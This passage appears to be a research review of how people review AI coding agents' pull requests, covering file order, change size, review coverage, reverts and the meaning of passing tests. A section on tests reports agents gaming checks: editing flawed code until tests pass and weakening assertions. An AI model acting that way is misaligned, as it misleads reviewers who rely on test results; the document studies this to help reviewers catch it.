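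The researchers also logged which files were on screen. Participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1, although the files were similar in length. They may have spent some of the extra time getting oriented. Most participants (73%) said a file's position had made no difference to whether they found the corner-case defect.

Fregnan and colleagues found similar evidence in records of 219,476 pull requests from 138 real Java projects. Files further down the list drew fewer comments, even after the analysis accounted for the number of changed lines and for test files attracting fewer comments. The correlation was weak (−0.20), and a missing comment is not necessarily a missed defect. In the study of 330,343 pull requests, later bug fixes were only slightly more common for files further down.

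The experiment used a change of roughly 250 lines. Fregnan and colleagues expected a stronger effect in longer lists of files, but kept theirs short so that participants wouldn't give up. Reviewers' attention may therefore fade more in an agent pull request with 40 files than their experiment suggests, though nobody has measured how much.

### Complex code and the urge to accept a suggestion

Longer changes are often more complex, but not always. A 300-line list of country codes is simple, while a ten-line function with nested conditions can take an hour to understand. Of the two large jEdit changes, change A was more than twice as long as change B, but change B had more independent paths through the code (a cyclomatic complexity of 83, compared with 57 for change A).

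In *The Effect of Complexity and Provenance on Code Review Decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) asked 385 people to review a change that came with a proposed revision, a small edit written in response to a reviewer's comment. GitHub lets people accept such revisions with one click. Participants saw either complex or simple code, with a revision that was either correct or incorrect and was labeled as written by either a human or an AI.

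Participants accepted incorrect revisions significantly more often when the code was more complex. The researchers had predicted this because they expected complex code to leave people less certain and more inclined to take a ready-made answer. Reviewers of agent pull requests are in a similar position, since the agent also presents a finished solution that is easy to accept. But *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) notes in its comparison of earlier experiments that these participants were judging individual revisions, which is a narrower task than approving a pull request.

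Labeling code as human-written or AI-written had no statistically supported effect on these decisions, and the researchers found no evidence that the label changed the effect of complexity. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, a November 2026 experiment in which most participants reviewed code several times a week, also found no bias from disclosing AI use, although the author's stated seniority did make a difference.

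Both results seem to conflict with the survey in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, whose respondents were less willing to accept AI-written revisions than human-written ones. The most likely reason is that the survey asked people what they would do, while the experiments gave participants code to judge. Someone who distrusts AI-written code in general may still judge a specific piece of code on its merits.

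Changing the label on code from human-written to AI-written leaves its defects the same, but real agents may make different mistakes from people. Finding no effect from the label therefore doesn't show that people review agents' code as well as they review human code.

### Several purposes in one change, and what splitting does

A tangled change serves two or more purposes, such as adding a feature and reorganising the code around it. Developers complain about these changes, and the standard advice is to split them. In an earlier user study, students did better on review-related tasks, in about the same time, when related edits were separated from unrelated ones. Di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2019) tried to confirm this with a controlled experiment in *The effects of change decomposition on code review*.

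Researchers recruited 28 people: 12 software developers, six PhD students and ten master's students. Participants first became familiar with JPacman, a small Java game, by adding three features to it. They then reviewed about 100 lines of changes across seven files. The changes gave one of the game's enemies new behaviour and moved a method shared by all the enemies into a common parent class. Half of the participants received the changes as one pull request, and the other half received two, one for each purpose. The researchers had planted three defects in the code.

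| Outcome | One tangled pull request (14 people) | Two separate pull requests (14 people) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects found, out of a possible 42 | 20 (48%) | 17 (40%) | 0.6 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 | 0.4 |
| Average review time | 14.2 min | 13.4 min | 0.66 |

Splitting did not help people find more defects. It also made no measurable difference to how well they understood the purpose of the changes, although people with two pull requests rated the changes as better structured.

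The only statistically significant benefit was fewer false alarms, where a reviewer reports a problem that isn't there. This result is based on seven comments, and the researchers tested many outcomes without correcting for multiple comparisons, so it could easily be due to chance. A few talkative participants could have produced the apparently large difference in suggested improvements.

di Biase and colleagues looked for explanations in recordings of the participants' screens. People with two pull requests more often opened related files to see how the changed code fitted in. The researchers think that this saved them from raising false alarms, and that it may also have used up any time that the simpler changes saved. Moving from one pull request to the other also cost some effort. As for the defects, the researchers suggest that reviewers may cope well enough with a tangled change of ordinary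 size, and that a benefit might appear with larger changes, or for maintainers who review many changes a day.

The changes may well have been too small for splitting to make a difference. In the jEdit experiment, the large changes were eight to 16 times as long as the small one. Here, everyone read the same 100 lines in a single session, whether in one piece or two. At that size, a reviewer can probably keep both purposes in mind.

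Even with few participants, the results make a large gain from splitting changes like these unlikely. A rough 95% interval, calculated from the published averages and spreads, runs from a loss of 26 percentage points in the detection rate to a gain of 12. The experiment doesn't show how splitting would affect review of a tangled change of 500 or 1,000 lines, which is the case that matters most for coding agents.

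Even then, splitting doesn't reduce the amount of code to read, so on its own it gives the reviewer no more time per line. It can help if the reviewer takes a break between the parts or hands one to a colleague, but neither happened in the experiment. A bad split can also hide mistakes. If one pull request changes the order of a method's arguments and another contains the calls to that method, a reviewer who sees only one of them is unlikely to notice a mismatch. Splitting by purpose, rather than just to stay under 400 lines, avoids most of this harm.

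Leaving code out of the review reduces how much reviewers have to read. In *An Industrial Case Study on Shrinking Code Review Changesets through Remark Prediction*, Baum, Herbold and Schneider (2018) used several years of records from a German software company to predict which parts of a change would draw no remarks from reviewers. They found that reviewers there could have skipped 25% of the parts and lost only about 1% of their remarks. Much of the reduction came from simple rules about syntax. Some of the company's developers opposed the idea of skipping parts of a change.

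The 1% includes only remarks that reviewers made, so a defect they missed in a skipped part wouldn't count as a loss. The rules also came from code that people wrote, so the parts they label safe to skip may not be safe when an agent wrote the code.

### Which order to show the files in

Rahman, Codabux and Roy surveyed 1,355 developers for *Breaking the Alphabet*, most of whom had more than a decade of experience. Only 10.2% considered alphabetical file order optimal, and 63.9% worried that it might make them miss bugs. More than half (57.6%) said it made them switch context more often, disrupted their reasoning and added to fatigue.

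These answers describe what people believe about their own reviewing. In Fregnan and colleagues' experiment, most participants denied that file position had affected them, although it clearly had affected the group for one defect. Survey respondents may make the opposite mistake and believe that file order affects them when it doesn't. People who dislike alphabetical order may also have been more likely to answer a survey about it.

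In *Not One to Rule Them All*, Bouraffa, Brandt and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the order in which reviewers commented on 23,241 pull requests from 100 Java and Python projects. All the pull requests closed before November 2023, so people wrote nearly all of the code. In 44.6% of them, the reviewer moved back up the alphabetical file list at least once to leave a comment. The table lists these habits and preferences alongside the evidence on accuracy.

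| Order | What reviewers prefer or do | Effect on defects found |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabetical | 10.2% call it optimal; comments followed it in 55.4% of pull requests | Reviewers found one of two planted defects less often in the last file |
| Largest diff first | Matched 20.6% of the reviews that broke alphabetical order | Not measured |
| Tests first | Matched 29% of such reviews where the change included both tests and production code | Same share in production code, more in test code |
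| Related code together | 66% want grouping by dependency and control over the order | Inconclusive |

Some of the matches in the middle column are coincidences. If a reviewer comments on only two files, and not in alphabetical order, the file with the larger diff will come first about half the time by chance. Comments are also weak evidence of reading order, because a reviewer may read every file from top to bottom and then write up the most serious problem first.

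Bouraffa and colleagues found that reviewers who broke alphabetical order commented on a larger share of the files and approved slightly fewer changes. Thoroughness may produce the unusual order rather than result from it, because a reviewer who comments on many files has more chances to return to earlier ones.

The case for showing the largest diff first comes from *Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process* (Bagirov et al., 2023), a study of the IntelliJ IDEA project. According to Bouraffa and colleagues' summary, this order put problematic files nearer the top than alphabetical order did. That should help if reviewers' attention fades, but it doesn't show whether they find more defects. The order also has a weakness when agents produce a lot of routine code, because it would put 600 lines of new test data above a three-line change to a permission check.

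The evidence on showing tests first is stronger, because an experiment with 93 developers compared reviewing strategies directly. Developers found a larger share of the defects in the tests when they reviewed the tests first, and about the same share of the defects in production code whichever strategy they used.

Grouping related code has the best theoretical argument behind it. If delocalized defects are hard to find because their parts are far apart, a tool could help by placing a method next to the code that calls it. Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli tested this idea in their jEdit experiment. They worked out which orders would be best and worst at keeping related parts together, and showed participants the two large changes in different orders.

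Among the 18 people who compared the best and worst orders that kept each file in one piece, the median rose from 5.5 defects found per hour with the worst order to 8.7 with the best. This looks promising, but with so few people it could be chance (p = 0.11). Another 18 compared orders that could break files up. Their median was also higher with the best order, but their mean was slightly lower. The researchers had calculated that they needed at least 60 participants but got 50, split into three groups.

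Of the 50 participants, 26 rated the change with the worse order as more complicated, while 13 said the better-ordered change was. Of the 37 people who dropped out during a review, 23 were in a badly ordered one, which is roughly what chance would produce, since about two thirds of the reviews were badly ordered by design.

Some file always comes last. If reviewers have limited attention, reordering the files mostly changes where they spend it, and the benefit depends on putting the files that need careful reading first. Fregnan and colleagues suggest that developers could tell reviewers where to start. A coding agent could do this for every pull request with little effort, but the quality of its advice would depend on how accurately it identified what the change affects. In the shop's pull request, it would probably have recommended starting with `prices.py`, and the German importer wasn't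 on the list of files.

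## How agent-written changes differ in size and in the review they get

Coding agents typically open short pull requests, although they can write long changes quickly. In public open-source data, agents' pull requests are mostly smaller than people's, but at one company the AI-written ones were larger. Projects merge large agent pull requests less often than small ones, and many agent pull requests get no recorded human review. These records don't show what share of the defects reviewers found.

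### AIDev and the traces that agents leave

Much of this research uses *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), a public dataset of 932,791 agent pull requests from 116,211 GitHub repositories, up to 1 August 2025. Researchers mostly work with a subset of 33,596 pull requests, which includes review comments and diffs, from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars (users star projects they like). A version made for a 2026 research competition also contains 6,618 human pull requests for comparison.

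GitHub doesn't record who or what wrote each line, so researchers look for traces that agents leave. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) used such traces to find 9,428 closed agent pull requests in 489 Python repositories, up to 20 November 2025. The table shows the traces and the share of pull requests that projects merged. Its last column comes from *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026), which compared the sizes of merged pull requests in AIDev.

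| Agent | Trace | Pull requests in the Python sample | Merged | Size of merged changes in AIDev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | Branch name starts with `codex/` | 6,057 | 90% | More varied |
| Devin | Devin's own bot account | 1,355 | 38% | Mostly small |
| GitHub Copilot | Branch name starts with `copilot/` | 1,259 | 69% | Most consistently small |
| Cursor | Branch name starts with `cursor/` | 541 | 54% | Mostly small |
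| Claude Code | Line naming Claude as co-author | 219 | 76% | More varied |

If a developer renames the branch or deletes the co-author line, an agent's pull request looks human-written. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues counted a pull request as human if it had no trace of an agent and its author wasn't a bot, so their human group probably includes some agent-written code. This makes the human and agent groups look more alike than they are.

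Codex also accounts for 64% of the agent pull requests in the Python sample. Projects merged 77% of the pull requests in the whole sample, but only about 55% of those not written by Codex. Findings about "agents" in such data therefore largely reflect Codex in 2025.

### Why studies disagree about which are larger

Ogenrwot and Businge compared 24,014 merged agent pull requests with 5,081 merged human ones, and the human ones were larger on every measure. Converted to probabilities, their effect sizes (Cliff's delta) mean that in a random pair of one human and one agent pull request, the human one would have more commits (saved steps in a change) about 77% of the time, more files 72% of the time and more changed lines 66% of the time, with ties counted as half. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026), which also covers rejected pull requests, found a median of one commit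 for agent pull requests and two for human ones, and found that agents touched fewer files.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite at a software company. The study followed 802 of the company's developers, who used Cursor and Claude Code, and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the chief technology officer asked developers to double their output of merged pull requests with AI. After that, the median size was 66 lines for pull requests the company labeled as AI-written and 41 for the rest.

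One likely reason for the disagreement is the kind of work people give to agents. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that agents in their open-source sample mostly did repetitive, well-structured tasks. At the company, about 90% of pull requests had the AI label by the end, so agents must have been doing most kinds of work there.

AIDev also stops in August 2025, whereas the company's records continue through two generations of Claude models that reviewers at the time considered large advances. The company's median pull request grew from 35 lines in early 2025 to 61 in April 2026. He and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of better models from that of developers using AI more, but either would make AIDev a poor guide to the size of agents' changes in late 2026.

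Results also depend on which repositories researchers include. In *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, projects merged 76.8% of the 31,268 closed agent pull requests. Peralta and colleagues included only repositories with at least 500 stars, and those projects merged 61% of 11,048 closed agent pull requests. A threshold that changes the merge rate this much could easily change the typical size of a pull request too.

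The mean and median size of pull requests can grow at different rates within one dataset. Dividing the company's monthly lines per developer by its monthly pull requests per developer gives a mean of about 247 lines per pull request in early 2025 and 288 in April 2026, an increase of 16%, while the median rose by 74%. The means are several times the medians because a few very large changes contribute most of the lines, even though He and colleagues had capped the largest 1%.

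Ogenrwot and Businge list 440,295 commits for their agent pull requests, or 18 each, compared with fewer than five for each human pull request. This would contradict their own finding that human pull requests have more commits. AIDev lists only 88,576 commits for the whole subset, alongside 711,923 records of individual files within commits, so the 440,295 figure probably counts files.

At the company, the typical AI-written change is well within the 200 to 400 lines that older studies recommend. But the share of the average developer's pull requests that have 500 or more lines rose from 10% to 14%, and reviewers are likely to miss the most in those.

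### Why projects merge fewer large changes

In *The Dose Makes the Agent*, Destefanis and colleagues (2026) used dose-response analysis, a method from drug research, to study how an agent's changes fare in review. They treated the size of a change as the dose and related it to the chance of merging and to friction during review. According to the summary in Farrag's *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), they found a negative relation for every agent. Since the pattern holds within each agent, it can't be just the result of one agent writing large changes that projects dislike.

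Other analyses find that the link between size and merging depends on how researchers measure size. In *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, each extra commit was associated with about 5% lower odds of merging, but the number of files and directories made no significant difference. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) reports no significant link with the number of commits after accounting for whether anyone reviewed the change and for history rewrites during review, but it does report that larger changes burden reviewers more. At He and colleagues' company, projects merged AI-labeled pull requests about as often as others, although the labeled ones were larger.

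Reviewers catching more problems is only one possible explanation for the lower merge rate of large changes. Projects also close pull requests for reasons such as duplication or inactivity, and large changes are more likely to overlap with other people's edits. Because of this overlap, *AgenticFlict* (2026), a study of merge conflicts (where Git cannot combine two sets of edits automatically), recommends controlling the size of AI-assisted changes.

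Large changes also contain more defects. Reviewers can therefore reject more large changes than small ones for good reasons and still miss a much larger share of the defects in them, as in this invented example, where each defective pull request has one serious defect.

| | 100 small pull requests | 100 large pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Defective | 10 | 40 |
| Closed before review, for conflicts, duplication or inactivity | 10 (1 defective) | 20 (8 defective) |
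| Reviewed | 90 (9 defective) | 80 (32 defective) |
| Rejected because the reviewer found the defect | 6 | 8 |
| Merged | 84 | 72 |
| Merged with the defect | 3 | 24 |
| Detection rate among reviewed changes | 67% | 25% |

The project merges fewer large pull requests than small ones, and its reviewers reject more of the large ones for real defects. Yet one in three of the large changes it merges is defective, compared with one in 28 of the small ones.

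Whether a pull request is merged may depend more on who submits it than on what it contains. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) modelled merge outcomes for 40,214 pull requests from the AIDev dataset using 64 features. The submitter's attributes were the strongest predictors for both human and agent pull requests, while review features had contrasting effects in the two groups. A merge rate therefore also reflects a project's relationship with its contributors.

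### How many agent pull requests nobody reviews

Estimates of the share of agent-written pull requests that get no human review range from about a tenth to well over half. Peralta and colleagues excluded 1,249 of their 11,048 pull requests (11%) because no person had commented, whereas Duma and colleagues found no recorded review on 61.4% of the pull requests in AIDev's subset. The two figures measure different things, since Peralta and colleagues count any human comment as involvement, even one telling the agent to fix a typo. Duma and colleagues also include smaller projects, where a single maintainer may merge changes without a formal review.

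*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) tracked merged pull requests over time in a different open-source collection. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged agent pull requests had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen towards the share for human pull requests, which held steady at about 14%. Projects seem to have started treating agents' work more like anyone else's.

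This improvement depends on who counts as a reviewer. In 40.1% of the agent pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had asked the agent for it. Agarwal and colleagues found that agent pull requests get independent review more often than human ones if this developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less often if the developer counts as the author. Both choices are plausible, because the developer didn't write the code and may read it critically, but also chose the task and may share the agent's misunderstanding of it. In the shop example, a maintainer who asked for support for "1,299.00" would probably also be thinking about that format and not about German prices.

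*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests made jointly by a human and an AI were closed without explicit review. Among these joint pull requests, those from developers with little ownership of the code were approved faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, the reverse of the pattern for human-only work. When a pull request has no review on GitHub, there is no record of a second person checking the code, though the developer may have inspected the agent's work in an editor before opening the pull request.

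*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers repositories of 224 organisations, including prominent AI developers, up to June 2026. About 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use got a formal review from someone other than the author. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. This gap is much smaller than the one Agarwal and colleagues saw in mid-2025.

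In the same analysis, human comments per thousand lines had dropped to 36% of their early-2024 level for AI-assisted pull requests and to 46% for the others. This suggests less thorough review, but like defect density, the measure can also fall because changes get longer.

The company's records show more clearly that human review became thinner. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of human reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. Over the study, the share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share approved without a comment stayed at about half. AI reviewers took over much of the work, and the share of pull requests they covered rose from about 19% to 84%.

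At the company, pull requests with the AI label were just as likely to get a human review as unlabeled ones by the same author in the same month, with size held constant. They also drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from the first human review to closing. The decline in human review affected labeled and unlabeled pull requests alike, so reviewers' limited time is a more likely cause than special trust in agents.

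These trends and the recovery in open source that Agarwal and colleagues describe may both be real, though they seem to conflict. A volunteer project can leave pull requests waiting until someone has time, whereas this company had set a target for merging more of them.

### What reviewers write about agents' code

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) covers 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects between 2022 and November 2025. Each conversation began with a comment on a specific block of changed code. AI reviewers started more than half of them, and only 6,519 (2.3%) began with a person reviewing an agent's code. Zhong and colleagues counted code as agent-written only when an agent's own account had opened the pull request, so code that a developer produced with an agent and submitted personally counted as human-written.

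Conversations that people started about agents' code had 11.8% more rounds than those about human-written code. Those about human-written code averaged 1.76 comments, so the increase is about one extra comment in every five conversations. These counts include the agent's own replies. In one 16-turn conversation, the agent offered to move some changes to a separate pull request, then said it couldn't create one. More rounds can therefore take the reviewer more effort without the reviewer reading the code more closely.

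Reviewers also asked fewer questions about agents' code. Requests to clarify the purpose or design of a change made up 17% of their opening comments, compared with 31% for human-written code. Comments that proposed a change without asking a question or pointing out a weakness made up 32.6%, compared with 11.7% for human-written code. An AI model sorted the comments, and its labels agreed closely with a researcher's on a sample of 383.

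The drop in questions could have several harmless explanations. The reviewer may have given the agent its task and already know the purpose, or the task may be simple. Reviewers may also take their questions elsewhere. In a survey in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers said they used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, and those exchanges wouldn't appear on GitHub. More worryingly, reviewers may have stopped trying to understand the code and may just be telling the agent what to change. The conversations alone can't show which of these is happening.

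Zhong and colleagues also report that reviewers' comments led directly to a related code change in 47.6% of conversations about human-written code but only 17.5% of those about agents' code. The two figures aren't comparable, so they don't show that agents ignore most feedback. About two thirds of the conversations about agents' code continued with a reply from the agent, so they couldn't count as leading directly to a change. Of those that ended after the reviewer's first turn, about 52% led to a change, slightly more than for human-written code.

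### What reverts can reveal about missed defects

At He and colleagues' company, the average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Not all of this increase was due to AI. Their main estimate is that AI use raised a developer's output to 1.46 times its earlier level. Reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier one, made up a slightly smaller share of all pull requests than before. One might expect more reverts if less human review had let many more serious defects through.

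This figure is the share of pull requests that are reverts, which differs from the share that someone later reverted. The difference matters most when comparing AI-labeled pull requests with others. After the company set its target, labeled pull requests were 6.7 percentage points less likely than others to be reverts. That suggests people usually create reverts without AI, but it doesn't measure how often they have to undo an agent's work. Reverts per developer increased to an estimated 1.4 times their earlier level, but total pull requests increased more, to 1.8 times.

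Even a direct count of reverted pull requests would capture few missed defects, because someone has to notice the problem, trace it to the right change and decide to undo that change instead of writing a fix. Suppose 5% of merged changes contain a serious defect, people trace half of those defects to their source within the study period, and they revert one in five of the changes they trace. The revert rate is then 0.5%. If the defect rate rose to 8%, people still traced half of the defects, and they reverted only one in eight of the traced changes, the revert rate would still be 0.5%. Developers may revert a smaller share as changes get larger, because undoing a large change also removes working code that other changes may already depend on.

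The shop's pricing error would probably never lead to a revert, because the fix would go into the German importer. Reverting the agent's pull request would bring back the original problem with "1,299.00".

The stable revert rate makes it less likely that agents' changes often broke the company's product in ways that people noticed within hours, because developers would probably have reverted many more of them. He et al. similarly see evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say that their measures miss defects, incidents and maintenance problems.

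They also looked for follow-up fixes. In the week after an AI-labeled pull request, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug-fix pull request in the same repository than after other pull requests. But the author was also 4.8 points more likely to open one for a new feature, so these authors seem to have been busier in general. This check can't detect fixes by a colleague or show whether a fix touched the same files.

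Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests with the same number of human ones and found that the agent pull requests were about as likely to introduce bugs, or less so. Most of the differences weren't statistically significant. If the agents had simpler tasks, though, similar defect rates would not show that their code is as reliable as human code.

However, at the level of AI use in April 2026, developers at the company were opening an estimated 2.6 times as many bug fixes as before, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. AI tools write more uniform titles, which makes fixes easier to identify and may explain part of the rise. He and colleagues had no access to the company's issue tracker, so they couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old defects or ones that agents had just introduced.

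## What passing tests say about an agent's code

When reviewers read less of each change, automatic tests have to catch more defects. A passing result is evidence that code works, but how strong that evidence is depends on how often flawed code also passes. Agents can make flawed code pass more often, because they can keep editing until the tests pass. Tests also can't measure everything maintainers care about.

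### How much a pass is worth

Suppose a project receives 1,000 agent pull requests, 600 of them are correct, and correct changes pass the tests 97% of the time. The table uses these invented numbers to compare two pass rates for flawed changes.

| | Flawed changes pass 40% of the time | Flawed changes pass 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Correct changes that pass | 582 | 582 |
| Flawed changes that pass | 160 | 380 |
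| Chance that a passing change is correct | 582 ÷ 742 = 78% | 582 ÷ 962 = 60.5% |
| Chance that a failing change is correct | 18 ÷ 258 = 7% | 18 ÷ 38 = 47% |

Without any tests, a change has a 60% chance of being correct. A pass multiplies the odds that it is correct by the pass rate of correct changes divided by the pass rate of flawed ones. In the left column this factor is 97 ÷ 40, or about 2.4. In the right column it is 97 ÷ 95, so a pass barely changes the odds.

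The right column describes an agent that edits flawed changes until they pass but rarely fixes what is wrong with them. Real agents also use test failures to find and repair mistakes. Suppose the agent repairs half of the 240 flawed changes that fail in the left column and gets the other half to pass with the flaw still there. Suppose it also gets the 18 failing correct changes to pass. All 1,000 changes now pass, and 720 are correct. The tests have helped improve the code, but the reviewer can no longer use their results to tell correct changes from flawed ones.

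*Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that measured this effect with two older models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models worked on 449 tasks, with AI-generated tests to guide them and hidden tests to check the outcome. At first, 229 of Claude's patches passed the generated tests, and 78% of those also passed the hidden ones. After Claude revised its code in response to test results, 251 patches passed the generated tests, but the share of those that also passed the hidden ones fell to 75%. For GPT-4o, the share fell from 67% to 64%.

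These drops are much smaller than in the invented example, because most of the patches had passed before any revision. The passes gained through revision were far less reliable. Each model gained 22, but only eight of Claude's and nine of GPT-4o's also passed the hidden tests. The numbers are small and the hidden tests can be wrong too, but a reviewer has reason to trust a first-time pass more than one that took several rounds of editing.

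### How flawed code can pass

In the online shop, the defect got through because no test included a German price. A coverage report, which shows which lines the tests ran, would not have revealed the gap, because the agent's one test runs every line of `parse_price`.

Wu and colleagues summarise an audit of 877 AI-written patches that had passed the tests SWE-bench Verified uses for scoring. Running all of the projects' available tests exposed 68 patches as faulty. The auditors also ran each patch and the human-written fix on the same generated inputs. The results differed for 260 patches, including 215 that the projects' tests had not caught. People then examined 77 of these patches and judged 22 incorrect and four correct, but could not decide about the other 51.

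The shop has no human-written fix to compare against, but a tool could run the old and new versions of `parse_price` on the same inputs. Both "1,299.00" and "12,50" used to cause an error and now return a number. The tool would flag both changes, but only someone who knew about the German price lists could tell the fix from the bug.

A test can also repeat the mistake in the code. An agent that reads the shop's request as "ignore commas in prices" will write code that does so and a test that confirms it. If it gets the expected value by running its own code, it might even write `assert parse_price("12,50") == 125000`, which would pass until someone fixed the bug. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) cites research showing that AI models write less accurate tests, which find fewer bugs, when their prompt contains incorrect code. An agent that writes its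 tests after its code is in that position. Asking a second agent to write the tests without seeing the code may help, though it could misread the request in the same way. Tests written by people can miss mistakes too. In one experiment, flawed programs passed the human evaluators' own tests.

Flaky tests sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code. If a defect makes a test fail half the time, someone who reruns it until it passes has an 87.5% chance of a pass within three runs. The reviewer then sees the same green tick as if the test had passed the first time, and can only tell the difference by checking how many runs it took.

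Agents can also weaken the tests. In the shop, an agent could replace `== 129900` with `is not None`, and the test would then accept any price. The diff would show the edit, so reviewers can look for removed or loosened checks in test files. There is no good estimate of how often agents do this. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) cites a benchmark of very long tasks in which agents gamed the check in 13.8% of runs. That figure includes shortcuts other than weakened tests, and ordinary pull requests involve much shorter tasks.

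Even with sound tests, the reported results can be wrong. In another audit that Wu and colleagues describe, researchers corrected the program that reads SWE-bench's test logs, and that correction alone changed the verdict on 79 patches in SWE-bench Verified. Ferris and Bonilla studied a healthcare platform that coding agents had built for an operator with no formal software training. One of the platform's audits stopped running without reporting a failure, and another report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had returned a result. If ten of 100 checks crash and 88 of the other 90 pass, such a report shows a 98% pass rate. Counts of the tests that ran, failed and were missing are therefore more useful than a tick alone.

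### What maintainers made of patches that had passed

METR's March 2026 study compared test results with the judgments of four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, who reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests written to fix issues in SWE-bench Verified. The code came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest of the five. Size was probably not the main difficulty, since the original human fixes changed only about 17 lines on average.

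The maintainers reviewed all 265 patches that had passed the benchmark's tests. They also reviewed 31 that had failed, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch among them for only one issue. METR therefore counted every failing patch as one that maintainers would reject.

Because the maintainers accepted only 68% of the 47 already merged human patches, METR divided each model's merge rate by 0.68. A model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted rate of 50%. Merge rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below test pass rates after this adjustment, and 34.9 points below without it.

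The adjustment assumes that maintainers are as likely to reject a good AI patch as a good human one. The 68% is also uncertain, since a 95% interval for 47 patches runs from about 54% to 80%. With METR's published averages, those two values give gaps of about 15 and 29 points. The gap appeared in all three projects. It was similar when METR counted patches that maintainers rated more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, so pickiness about final details is unlikely to explain it.

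For each rejection, the maintainers gave a main reason:

- **Core functionality:** the patch did not resolve the issue, or it had bugs.
- **Breaks other code:** the patch damaged something else in the project.
- **Code quality:** the patch was too wordy, for example, or ignored the project's conventions.

If the maintainers were right, the tests missed a defect in any code rejected for core functionality or for breaking other code. But code rejected for its quality may work perfectly, so the 24-point gap is not an estimate of hidden bugs.

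The reasons for rejecting patches changed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more core functionality problems in its passing patches. With Claude Opus 4, many patches that would previously have failed the tests passed, and their only problem was poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models.

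METR could not run CI on the old versions of the projects, so it told the maintainers that the patches had passed an automated grader built from tests. Since they heard this about every patch, the study can't show how test results affect reviewers. The assurance may have made them less watchful, while the lack of CI may have led them to reject some working code. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents.

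The agents had only one attempt at each task and no chance to respond to feedback, which a human contributor would normally have. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the remaining problems and does not describe the gap as a fundamental limit on what agents can do.

### FrontierCode and the models of late 2026

FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, tests newer models against a broader standard. More than 20 open-source developers built its tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Introducing FrontierCode* that tests check whether the code behaves correctly, automatic rules can limit how much of the project it changes, and an AI model judges qualities such as readability. The maintainers mark some requirements as blockers, meaning they would not merge a change that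 failed to meet them. A patch that misses a blocker scores zero, and any other patch gets a weighted share of the available points.

One task shows why tests of behaviour aren't enough. The agent had to create a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout a C++ project. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and wrote the rest directly to the error output. The user would see the same text either way. But if someone later changed the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line of a multi-line warning would go there. The maintainer had made this a blocker.

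Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released on 27 October, keeps the method and makes the tasks harder. On average, its reference solutions change 89% more lines and 67% more files than those in version 1.1. It also puts more emphasis on thoroughness, meaning that the agent should meet requirements it can infer from the code. For example, an agent told about a bug in one place should also fix the same bug in similar code. The shop's agent needed this kind of thoroughness to notice the German importer.

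| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

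In November, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 49.1%, the best result in the comparison in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

These scores are not merge rates, because a patch that clears every blocker can still earn only part of the points. Claude Opus 5.5 could score 45.5% by writing perfect patches in 45.5% of its attempts, or by clearing every blocker in 91% of them and earning half the points each time. At least 45.5% of its patches therefore cleared every blocker, and the share is probably higher.

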